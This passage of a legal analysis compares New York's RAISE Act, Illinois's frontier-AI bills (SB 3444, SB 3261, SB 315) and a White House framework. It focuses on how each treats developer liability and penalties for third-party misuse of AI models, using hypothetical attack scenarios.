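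The difference matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a developer's tests suggest a 5% chance that someone will use its model in a nerve-agent attack within a year. Most people would call the release reckless, and a jury in a negligence suit could easily find the attack foreseeable. But an event with a 5% chance is not probable in the everyday sense, and on that reading the attack would not have been a critical harm under RAISE, however many people it killed.

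The attorney general could have argued for a less strict reading of "probable." Lawyers have long used the phrase "natural and probable consequences" of careless conduct, often to mean little more than the consequences a sensible person would expect. A judge might have read "probable" as part of that traditional phrase and not as a likelihood above 50%.

The attorney general could also have argued that the conduct was probable if at least one user was likely to attempt it, even if no particular user was. Suppose 100 million people use a model, and each has a one-in-100-million chance of attempting a chemical attack in a given year. Any particular user almost certainly won't, but the chance that at least one will is about 63%. The text referred to the conduct of "the intervening human actor", which favours looking at the individual attacker. However, courts usually judge foreseeability by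 the kind of act, without requiring the defendant to have foreseen who would commit it. By that standard, some misuse of a very popular model may well be probable.

### Whether anything could have prevented it

The condition on prevention resembles the breach question in a negligence suit. The phrase "alternative design" also recalls product liability law, which often requires an injured person to show that a safer design was feasible.

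The word "mitigated" made the state's case easier to prove. In a negligence suit, the victim normally has to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury. Under RAISE, the state could apparently have met this requirement by proving that the precaution would have made the attack less severe.

### What the test governed

The test was part of the definition of "critical harm", so it mattered only where the act used that term. Before releasing a model, a large developer had to implement a safety protocol and "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It could not release the model if doing so would create such a risk. It also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. For violations of these rules, the attorney general could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, or up to $30 million for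 a later one, without showing that anyone had been hurt.

The test did not apply to private suits. The act created no private right of action and left other law in place, so a victim suing for negligence would have faced the ordinary rules and would not have had to show that the crime was "probable".

Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2025) calls the three conditions a "legal defense" to liability for critical harm. This is misleading, because the act did not make developers liable for critical harm as such. The label also obscures who had the burden of proof. California's model instruction requires a defendant to prove that a crime was a superseding cause, but under RAISE the state would presumably have had to prove all three conditions, because they were part of the definition it was relying on.

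The test fitted the release ban awkwardly. The ban applied before any crime had happened, so a court would have had to imagine future attackers and decide whether their conduct would meet the conditions. Releasing the model in the 5% example looks clearly unreasonable, but if the attack would not be a "probable" consequence, it would not be a critical harm and the ban would not apply.

The condition on prevention could also have weakened the ban. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can guide novices through making a nerve agent, and anyone can strip out its safeguards in an hour. The developer could argue that no reasonable safeguard would stop the misuse, so any attack would fall outside the definition. If a court accepted this, the ban would have been weakest for the models that are hardest to make safe.

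The attorney general could have argued persuasively that the developer had a different design available, which was to leave weapons chemistry out of the training data, and a security measure, which was to keep the weights on its own servers. The act also required protocols to address misuse "including by sophisticated actors", which would make little sense if such misuse hardly ever counted. A court would probably have agreed with the state about prevention. The word "probable" would have been harder for the state to overcome, because it is in the text and a court has to give it some meaning.

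### How the test became stricter

Bores introduced the first version on 5 March 2025. Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), harm by an intervening human actor counted if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the actor to inflict it. Like the earliest draft of SB 1047, this test compared the actor's position with and without the developer's help. It did not require the state to show that the harm was foreseeable, probable or preventable.

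The three conditions had replaced that wording by 9 June, when the final version was printed. Legislators also narrowed the category for models that commit crimes, from those acting with "limited" human intervention to those acting with no meaningful intervention. They dropped annual audits, whistleblower protections and a ban on contracts that shifted liability to users. They set fixed maximum penalties in place of penalties based on a developer's spending on computing power. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March text, and up to $10 million under the June text.

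It isn't clear who proposed the three conditions. Several industry and free-market groups had raised the issue of third-party misuse in a letter to legislative leaders, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They objected that developers would be responsible for misuse even of applications that others had built on their models, and compared this to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. They argued that a developer "cannot reasonably foresee, let alone control, every possible misuse".

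The letter did not mention that the March text already limited responsibility for harm by others. But the later conditions on foreseeability and prevention closely match the letter's complaint, so industry pressure is a plausible explanation for them. Baker McKenzie reports that New York modelled the bill on SB 1047 and narrowed it to avoid similar opposition. In a 24 June interview, Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), Bores explained how amendments had curtailed the bill.

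### Scenario A under the three conditions

The chemical attack in scenario A seriously injures 120 people, above the threshold of 100, and involves one of the listed weapons. The user is plainly an intervening human actor, so the state would have had to meet all three conditions.

The developer would argue that it was not a substantial factor, because the user chose the target, bought the ingredients and released the weapon. The state would reply that the user could not have made the weapon without expert help. The state should win unless the user had other help.

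On foreseeability, the state's best evidence would again be the developer's own safety plan, with its measures against chemical weapons. It could also cite public warnings about similar dangers. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) mentions OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. The developer would concede that it had foreseen the possibility of an attack but deny that one was probable. It might add that millions of people had used its earlier models without a single chemical attack. This would be its strongest argument, and the result would depend on how literally the court read "probable".

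The developer would have a weaker argument on prevention, because it had promised the missing safeguard, which suggests that the safeguard was practical and affordable. It could argue that this user would have got around the safeguard or switched to a rival's model. The state could answer that even an imperfect safeguard might have mitigated the attack by leaving the user with a weaker weapon.

Even if the state lost the argument over "probable", it could still have sought a penalty, because a developer that skips a promised safeguard has arguably failed to implement its safety protocol, whether or not the later attack counts as a critical harm. The three conditions would have mattered more if the state also alleged that the developer should never have released the model. The maximum penalty for a first violation works out at about $83,000 per injured person, though the injured people would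 not have received it.

### Why scenario B never reached the test

The $2 billion of damage in scenario B is twice the threshold, but the attack involves none of the listed weapons. It could only have been a critical harm if the model had acted with "no meaningful human intervention", but the criminal directed it at every step. A court would therefore have had no reason to consider whether the crime was probable or preventable.

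The category for models that commit crimes included "the solicitation or aiding and abetting" of a crime, which suggests that legislators had some human criminals in mind. This would have given the attorney general an argument that is unavailable under SB 53. But the model still had to act without meaningful human intervention. A model that sought out a would-be hacker and coached him unprompted might meet that test, but one that followed a criminal's orders would not.

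The test for intervening actors therefore had little effect outside weapons cases, because when a human was involved enough to have inflicted the harm, the model had usually not acted alone. The main exception would be a criminal who chose a target, started an agent and left it running.

The developer in scenario B might still have had to report the attack. Reportable safety incidents included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack could count as such evidence, because a model that can carry out most of a $2 billion attack under supervision may be close to carrying one out alone.

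### The agreement with the governor

A New York governor who wants changes to a bill can negotiate chapter amendments. The governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second one containing the agreed changes, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains.

Hochul's opening proposal matched SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators thought it too weak but eventually agreed to use it as the base in return for some stricter rules. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism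 could apply to "probable", but it applies at least as well to "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk".

She signed the second bill on 27 March 2026. The text, which the New York State Senate (2026) had printed in January, repeals the original article and contains none of the three conditions. It adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the undefined phrase "materially contribute".

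### Eight days in March

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Legislators had passed the second bill by 11 March, but it did not reach the governor until 20 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original act, including its test for intervening actors, therefore seems to have been in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March.

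In the New York State Assembly's matching version of the second bill, a section that took effect immediately changed the original act's effective date to 1 January 2027. The repeal and the new rules take effect that same day. The postponement therefore suspended the original act after it had already taken effect, and the new rules will replace it on the day it would have resumed.

In theory, the attorney general could try to penalise a developer that released a new model without a safety protocol during those eight days. The developer would argue that the postponement had eliminated the claim. No such case appears to be public.

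### What New York lost and gained

| | Signed in December 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | more than 50, in a single incident |
| Harm by an intervening human actor | counts only under the three conditions | no separate test |
| Crimes by models acting alone | any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft |
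| Information already public | no exclusion | excluded |
| Safeguards | "appropriate safeguards" required | developer must follow its own framework |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | prohibited | not prohibited |
| Strictest duties fall on | developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
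| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact and lists three changes: the revenue threshold, the lower penalties and the later start date. The list leaves out the changes that matter most for third-party misuse: the amendments also removed the release ban, the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the test for intervening actors.

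Dropping the test made the definition wider. A risk now has to be "foreseeable and material", but the crime no longer has to be probable. A 5% chance of a nerve-agent attack would surely qualify, and so would the risk of an attack that injures 70 people, which was too small for the original act to cover. The duties attached to the definition are much weaker, however. A large developer that finds such a risk has to assess it, publish a summary and follow its own framework, but it can still release the model.

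The replacement text also removed the duty to report most near misses. The original act would have required a developer to report stolen weights if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The new text, like California's law, requires a developer to report the theft only if it results in death or injury.

The sponsors did win some improvements on SB 53. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that period can start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In scenario A, the 72 hours could therefore start before the developer was certain of its model's role in the attack.

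New York's penalties are also higher than California's. A developer that skipped a safeguard, made a false statement about it and failed to report an attack would face a maximum of $3 million in California. In New York the maximum would be $7 million if a court treated the second and third violations as "subsequent", and under the original RAISE Act it would have been $70 million. Scenario B falls outside New York's new definition, as it falls outside California's.

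### Models that outsiders have modified

Hochul also said in her memo on signing the original act that if an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" of the incident. The memo appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

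The allowance would mainly help developers that publish their weights. If a criminal downloads a model, removes its safeguards and runs it on a private computer, the developer has no record of what the model did. The developer could report the attack and explain what it does not know.

The second bill does not contain this allowance, so the allowance has no clear legal force. That may not matter, because the new law requires only a short, plain description of the incident, lets developers file amended reports, and does not prevent them from admitting uncertainty. The allowance also does not excuse developers from reporting, and it is much weaker than the exemption for substantially modified models that trade groups had sought in California.

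### Before 1 January 2027

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports. From 1 January 2027, large developers cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The office can charge $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file. By early December 2026, the state had opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the act.

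The office can also make rules, a power that California's law doesn't broadly give to its Office of Emergency Services. It may consider further reporting requirements if they serve the act's purpose of safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask for reports of near misses or human-directed cyberattacks. A developer would probably object that the legislature had deliberately limited reporting to critical safety incidents. The power covers reporting and publication, so the office would find it difficult to use it to bring back the release ban.

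## Illinois in 2026: a liability shield proposed and an audit law passed

While New York was replacing the RAISE Act, Illinois legislators were considering two bills. SB 3444 would have protected developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters, and SB 3261 would have banned the release of dangerous models. In May 2026 the legislature instead passed SB 315, which uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires yearly outside audits.

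| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | protects developers from liability for critical harm | requires safeguards and bans models that pose an unreasonable risk | requires a published framework, incident reports and audits |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | more than 50, in a single incident | more than 50, in a single incident |
| Causal phrase | "caused or materially enabled" | "materially contribute" | "materially contribute" |
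| Outside audits | none | yearly from 2027 | yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for developers | none | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outcome | not enacted | not enacted | signed on 6 July 2026 |

### What SB 3444 would have protected

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. Under section 10 of the bill, which appears as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if:

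- it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly;
- it had published a safety and security protocol, and followed it before releasing the model;
- it published a transparency report when it released the model.

The definition of critical harm closely follows the original RAISE Act. It uses the same thresholds (100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage) and the same two categories, which are weapons and crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human intervention". It leaves out the RAISE Act's test for intervening human actors.

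A broader definition would have given developers more to guard against in New York, but would have protected them from more lawsuits in Illinois. The Illinois shield also had an odd effect at the threshold. If each seriously injured victim of a chemical attack had a claim worth $1 million, a careless developer could owe $99 million for 99 victims but nothing for 100. Its lawyers would therefore have a reason to argue for a higher victim count.

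In Scenario B, a criminal directs the model step by step in an attack on a utility. Because a human is in charge throughout, the $2 billion of damage would not have counted as a critical harm, and the utility could have sued for negligence as usual. To get the shield, the developer would have had to argue that its model acted more or less alone, which is another reversal, since under SB 53 it would argue the opposite.

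The shield covered anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing power, whatever their revenue.

### Carelessness and recklessness

A company is careless if it fails to notice a danger that a reasonable company would have noticed. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead without a good reason. SB 3444 did not define recklessness, so courts would have had to decide how much the developer needed to know.

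The bill would have barred negligence claims over critical harms if the developer met the publication conditions. A victim who proved that the developer had ignored an obvious precaution would still have lost, unless the developer had also been reckless. The developer would rarely have needed to argue that the criminal's act was a superseding cause, because a judge could have dismissed the claim without deciding that question.

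The defence might still have mattered in cases of recklessness. The shield covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled", but a developer lost it only if it intentionally or recklessly "cause[d]" them. Suppose executives knew that their model could guide novices through making a nerve agent, and released it. They could have argued that they recklessly enabled an attack but that the attacker caused it. A court might well have rejected this argument, since the exception would then rarely apply in weapons cases. But the difference in wording favoured the developer, as it did in SB 1047's section on penalties.

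Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thought the bill set the bar "very low" for developers. Munis (2026) quotes her in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* explaining that state of mind typically does not matter when a company does something highly dangerous. That is true under strict liability, which applies to activities such as blasting, but courts have not settled whether it applies to AI development. Lior also expected intent to be very hard to prove. Recklessness would be easier to prove because internal test results and emails could show what the company knew, but victims would have to obtain them first.

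### Other ways to qualify

A developer could have qualified for the shield without publishing a protocol or report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also have been "deemed" to comply by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Alternatively, it could have signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation and allowing the agency to release information about models already available to the public. The developer would have had to certify a federal agreement to the state attorney general. A false certification would have violated the act, but the act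 set no penalty.

These routes were loosely drafted. A developer had to agree to be bound by the European requirements, but the bill did not expressly require it to meet them. The federal agency had to be able to evaluate the models, but the models did not have to pass. The bill also deemed the developer to have complied with all of section 10(a), including the condition about recklessness. Read literally, this might have protected even a reckless developer that had signed a federal agreement. A court would probably have limited it to the publication conditions, since "complying" is an odd word for not recklessly causing mass deaths.

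Section 25 also treated a developer as complying with the Illinois act if it complied with another state's substantially similar framework. California's SB 53 already required OpenAI and other large developers to publish frameworks, so doing so might have protected them in Illinois too.

The same section would have ended the act if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers, by statute or regulation. The shield would have ended with it, even if the federal rules gave developers no protection from lawsuits. The bill was meant to make liability predictable, but it did not specify how much overlap was enough or what would happen to claims over attacks that had already happened.

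### OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides

OpenAI was backing the bill by 10 April (Tolomia, 2026). The trade publication PPC Land (2026) saw this as a change of approach, since OpenAI had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. According to Munis, OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. It also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

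Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The phrase overstates the shield, which did not cover smaller harms or reckless developers, but it is a fair criticism of how the bill would have treated negligence claims after a catastrophe.

Gabriel Weil called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible". He thought it offered nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Weil favours strict liability for frontier developers and has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. Someone with his views would object to almost any shield, but a person who prefers ordinary negligence law could also think Illinois was getting too little in return for this one.

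### The best case for the shield

A frontier developer cannot easily predict what it would owe after a chemical attack. Courts disagree about duty and superseding cause, the damages could exceed any insurance policy, and a jury would judge the company's precautions after hearing from the victims. A company that knows it will not have to pay can raise money and release useful models more confidently. The benefit might be greatest for smaller developers, which could not survive one large judgment.

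The shield would also have given smaller developers of frontier models a strong reason to publish their protocols and test results voluntarily. Illinois had no frontier AI law when Cunningham filed the bill, and SB 53's duty to publish a framework applies only to large developers. Governments and rival companies could have learned from the published protocols and results, and researchers could have criticised them.

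A developer could meet SB 3444's publication requirement without taking adequate care. Section 15 required only a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing, thresholds, safeguards and other practices, and set no minimum standard for any of them. A company could describe a day of basic tests, carry them out, publish the results and receive the same protection as a company that had spent months on testing. If the first company honestly believed that a day was enough, it would be difficult to call it reckless.

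The shield would also have weakened the financial reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and reduces the chance of an attack that does $2 billion of harm from 1% to 0.5%. On average it prevents $10 million of harm, so a reasonable company would pay for it. Under negligence law, a company that left it out could owe up to $2 billion. Under SB 3444, a company that had never promised the safeguard would save $5 million and probably owe nothing after an attack. It would still have reason to protect its reputation, and its managers might care about the victims, but both are also true under negligence law.

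SB 3444 gave developers full protection in return for a document whose quality nobody outside the company had to judge. A more limited shield could still have given them some predictability, for example by capping damages or by letting a published protocol serve as evidence of care, as SB 1047 did.

### Certification in exchange for protection

Two earlier proposals would have had an outside party assess developers. In his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed that private bodies authorised and overseen by the government certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from tort liability for their customers' misuse of their models.

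California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the same year, applied a similar idea. It would have let "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage.

Ball's proposal differs from SB 3444 mainly in that a developer would have to satisfy a certifier, who could refuse a company whose testing took only a day. SB 3444 had no such step. The proposal also targets third-party misuse more directly. The Illinois shield depended on the size and kind of disaster, and it covered harm a model did on its own as well as harm done by criminals.

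One weakness of certification is that if developers can choose among several certifiers, a certifier may win business by being lenient, so government oversight has to be good enough to prevent this. A legislature would also have to decide how much protection a certificate provides. It could make the certificate a complete defence, but then victims would lose even if the certifier had missed an obvious danger. Or it could have the certificate create a presumption that the developer took care, which victims could rebut with evidence. Developers would still use the superseding-cause defence under a presumption, because some victims' cases would get far enough for a court to consider it.

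### SB 3261: safeguards, a release ban and child safety

Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. As introduced, the bill used SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but imposed stronger duties. It required large developers to write a plan to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk and to put appropriate safeguards in place. It also barred them from using or deploying a model that would pose such a risk.

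This would have made SB 3261 the strictest of the three bills on misuse by others. A developer that found its model could guide novices through making a nerve agent could not have complied just by publishing an accurate description of the problem. Developers would also have had to report stolen weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone had been hurt. SB 53 and SB 315 require such a report only after a death or injury.

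Anthropic supported SB 3261, although in 2024 it had objected to SB 1047 for letting the state enforce safety rules before any harm occurred. SB 3261 also allowed such enforcement, but with far smaller penalties.

The bill also covered chatbots with at least a million monthly users that children were likely to use. It required large providers to assess and reduce the risk that a chatbot would physically injure a child or cause severe emotional distress, and to report any resulting deaths and injuries. Under the introduced text, the attorney general could seek up to $50,000 from a provider that violated the act, for instance by failing to follow its own plan. The text did not make the child's injury a violation in itself or provide for damages to the family, so it was narrower than Munis suggested in writing that developers "would be held liable" if their models harmed a child in these ways.

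Another bill, SB 3502, would have addressed damages directly. According to its synopsis, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* covered product liability suits against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and breach of warranty. A deployer, roughly a business that uses an AI system, would have been liable as if it were the developer if it intentionally misused the product contrary to the warranty and so caused the harm. This would have given victims another company to sue, and the synopsis does not mention releasing the original developer from liability.

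### How SB 315 became law

SB 315 had been stuck in the Senate since April 2025. In May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen replaced its entire text. She filed her first amendment on 11 May, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan. Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444, joined SB 315 as a co-sponsor that week.

SB 3444 seems to have stalled in committee. The last entry in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), dated 27 March, gives the committee until 24 April to act. In mid-April, experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

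When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, he complained that Congress and the president had not passed similar legislation and said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability at ordinary people's expense, Capitol News Illinois reported.

### What the audits check

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, would be familiar to a developer that already complies with SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in California and New York. The Illinois act is the only one of the three laws that requires independent audits.

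From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report any material failure to comply. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

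In scenario A, an auditor could discover the missing safeguard before the attack, which is the main advantage of the Illinois law over California's. But if the developer drops the safeguard in February and the auditor arrives in November, the user has nine months to carry out the attack before the audit begins.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework but does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a company with vague promises could pass every year. SB 3261 would have partly addressed this by requiring auditors to list the parts of a plan that were too unclear to check, but SB 315 has no such requirement.

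SB 315 also treats future federal rules more cautiously than SB 3444 would have. It stays in force, but a developer can comply with it by following a federal regime that the state has designated, only if that regime's requirements for incident reports and audits are equivalent or stricter.

### What SB 315 provides on lawsuits and on blaming others

SB 315 contains no liability shield, no test for intervening human actors and no rule on superseding causes. Its two provisions on private lawsuits are Section 25, which provides that nothing in the act establishes "a private right of action associated with violations of this Act", and Section 30, which preserves duties and remedies under other law.

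The first May amendment to Senate Bill 315 already preserved other remedies and gave enforcement to the attorney general, but it did not mention private rights of action. Edly-Allen added a clause on them in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May. The Daily Herald accurately reported that, with this change, the bill "doesn't create a pathway for private citizens to sue". Developers can still face civil liability, because they can owe civil penalties to the state under SB 315 and the clause does not bar suits under other law.

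The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank, gives a reason for leaving enforcement to the state. It warns that private lawyers who can profit from enforcing regulations may bring speculative claims even if nobody was hurt, and keep the penalties. This concern is reasonable for suits over technical violations, such as a late report, but it does not support a shield like SB 3444's, because a negligence claim already requires an injury.

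The same amendment briefly gave developers another way to avoid responsibility. Its definition of "frontier developer" excluded the company that originally trained a model "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version of that model". If a criminal had downloaded a model and removed its safeguards, the original developer could have argued that the law's duties no longer applied to it. Trade groups had asked California for a similar exemption.

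The exemption may have been broader than anyone intended, because the sentence did not limit it to the modified version. Read literally, it could have meant that a company stopped being a frontier developer altogether as soon as a stranger altered one copy of its model. A court would probably have rejected that reading, but a second Illinois General Assembly *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on 21 May, deleted the passage on the day the Senate voted. As in California, a developer that publishes its weights therefore has to consider what others may do with them.

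### Scenario A under SB 3444

The attack seriously injures 120 people and involves a chemical weapon, so it would be a critical harm if the model materially enabled it. Whether the victims could sue for negligence would then depend on when and why the developer skipped its safeguard.

If the developer released the model without the safeguard, it did not follow its protocol "prior to the release", so it would not qualify for the shield in the ordinary way. The victims could then sue for negligence, and the developer could argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause.

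A developer that had the safeguard running at release and switched it off a month later could argue that it had met the condition. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor deployed models, but the shield did not clearly depend on the developer actually doing so.

The bill would give even more protection to a developer with a federal testing agreement. It would treat the developer as compliant as long as it had produced a suitable protocol, so the developer could claim the shield even if it had never installed the safeguard.

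In either of the last two cases, the victims would have to prove recklessness. They would probably fail if an engineer had disabled the safeguard by mistake and nobody had noticed. They would have a good chance if managers had seen tests in which the model helped novices make chemical weapons and had then dropped the safeguard to meet a launch date. The developer would still argue that the attacker, not the company, had caused the injuries.

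The state would collect nothing, because SB 3444 set no penalties.

### Scenario A under SB 315

The attack falls within SB 315's definition of catastrophic risk for the same reasons as under SB 53, and the developer has to report it within 72 hours, as in New York.

The penalty depends partly on the year. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish and follow a framework or undergo audits until 2028. The Daily Herald reported that legislators had moved the effective date to 2028, which is true only of those duties. If the developer skips the safeguard in 2027, the attorney general will find it hard to penalise. If the developer also falsely claims that the safeguard is running and then fails to report the attack, the maximum for those two violations is $4 million, provided a court treats the second as "subsequent". From 2028, skipping the safeguard would also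 be a violation, raising the maximum to $7 million, as in New York.

The injured people can still sue for negligence without proving recklessness, however many of them there are. If an auditor had reported the missing safeguard before the attack, the injured people could use the published report as evidence that the developer knew the safeguard was missing.

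## Federal proposals to bar state penalties for third-party misuse

On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to let states "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The request, which could protect developers in every state, is the last line of the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of White House recommendations. It came six weeks after an Illinois senator filed the liability shield in SB 3444.

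This recommendation has no legal force. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the recommendations as nonbinding, and Congress has not enacted this one. But it comes close to making the kitchen-knife argument federal policy, and anyone drafting a bill from it would have to define several of its terms.

### The framework's other limits on states

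Congress can displace state law, which is called preemption, but it twice declined to do so for AI in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year supporters failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill, as SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) reports. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to draft a national policy, which became the White House framework.

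Supporters of preemption argue that a developer sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest state effectively sets the rules for the whole country. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* names California and New York as the main sources of such rules.

The White House also recommended that states not regulate AI development or unduly burden people's use of AI for anything they could lawfully do without it. States would keep their "laws of general applicability", including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep control of zoning for data centres and of their own agencies' use of AI.

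The ban on state regulation of AI development would affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois more than the misuse provision would. Those laws apply to companies because they train very large models, so Congress could displace most of the laws' duties with that ban alone. The misuse provision would mainly affect what was left, such as negligence suits and state laws on how companies deploy AI.

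The White House proposed little to replace the state rules. It advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. It recommended more law enforcement against AI-enabled scams, and it wanted national-security agencies to understand what frontier models can do and plan for the dangers.

### Fines or damages

A penalty usually means a punishment, such as a fine paid to the state, while damages compensate the person who was hurt. If Congress used "penalize" in this narrow sense, a federal ban would stop states from fining developers over users' crimes but would leave victims free to sue.

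The framework gives this reading some support. Its section on children warns Congress against "open-ended liability" that leads to excessive litigation, but its line about misuse doesn't mention lawsuits, so the omission may have been deliberate. However, the warning shows that the administration was worried about lawsuits as well as fines.

Courts have also treated damages as a form of state regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from imposing their own "requirements" on certain medical devices also barred negligence claims by injured patients. The Court reasoned that a jury that awards damages is in effect telling the manufacturer to do something differently. A developer could make the same argument about a federal ban on state penalties, although "penalize" describes damages less naturally than "requirements" does.

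Commentators interpret the line differently. Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) says the framework "preempts private civil litigation", except possibly where the model itself did not work properly. This is an overstatement, because the framework is a list of recommendations and has no preemptive effect. Proskauer (2026) more cautiously describes the proposal as a limit on state-law penalties.

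Stanciuc reported that the White House later preferred lawsuits to new rules. This fits the narrow reading better, because it would be strange for an administration with that preference to want to bar lawsuits whenever a criminal was involved. But officials may have changed their minds since March.

### The developer's conduct or the user's

The White House wording should not affect a California fine against a developer for ignoring its own safety framework. SB 53 doesn't require proof of harm, so the fine punishes the developer's conduct. The wording should not affect a New York fine for failing to report an attack either. Although the user's crime creates the duty to report, the fine punishes the developer's failure to do so.

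The size of a fine is harder to classify. Suppose the attorney general sought $100,000 under SB 53 over a skipped safeguard that nobody had exploited, and the maximum of $1 million over one that a user exploited to injure 120 people. The developer could argue that the extra $900,000 was for the user's crime. The state would answer that people are often punished more heavily when their carelessness causes serious harm, as when a reckless driver who kills someone faces a longer sentence than one who hits a fence.

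This problem is greatest in negligence suits. The victim has to prove that the developer was careless, so the developer pays because of its own fault, but the amount depends on the harm that the criminal did. The framework doesn't specify whether "for a third party's unlawful conduct" refers to the reason for the liability or to the harm used to calculate it.

The wording also protects developers only when somebody else has broken the law. No criminal directed the Hugging Face breach, so a state could still have penalised OpenAI for it. SB 53's oversight test already favours developers that can point to a human supervising a cyberattack, and the White House wording would give them another reason to look for a criminal to blame.

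### Whether a general negligence claim would survive

Negligence law is a clear example of a law of general applicability, because it applies to taxi drivers, hospitals and software companies alike. On that basis, the victims of a chemical attack could still sue the developer.

The exception protects the states' "police powers" to "enforce" general laws, which may suggest action by state officials more than suits by injured people. The framework also doesn't specify whether the exception or the line about misuse prevails when they conflict. If the exception prevails, states lose only penalties under laws written specifically for AI. If the line about misuse prevails, a state could still sue a developer for lying to customers about its safeguards, but victims might be unable to recover damages for what a criminal did with the model.

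The first interpretation seems better, because Congress would have little reason to preserve general laws and then remove one of the most important ones without mentioning it. A careful drafter would settle the point by adding that nothing in the statute affects claims based on the developer's own negligence.

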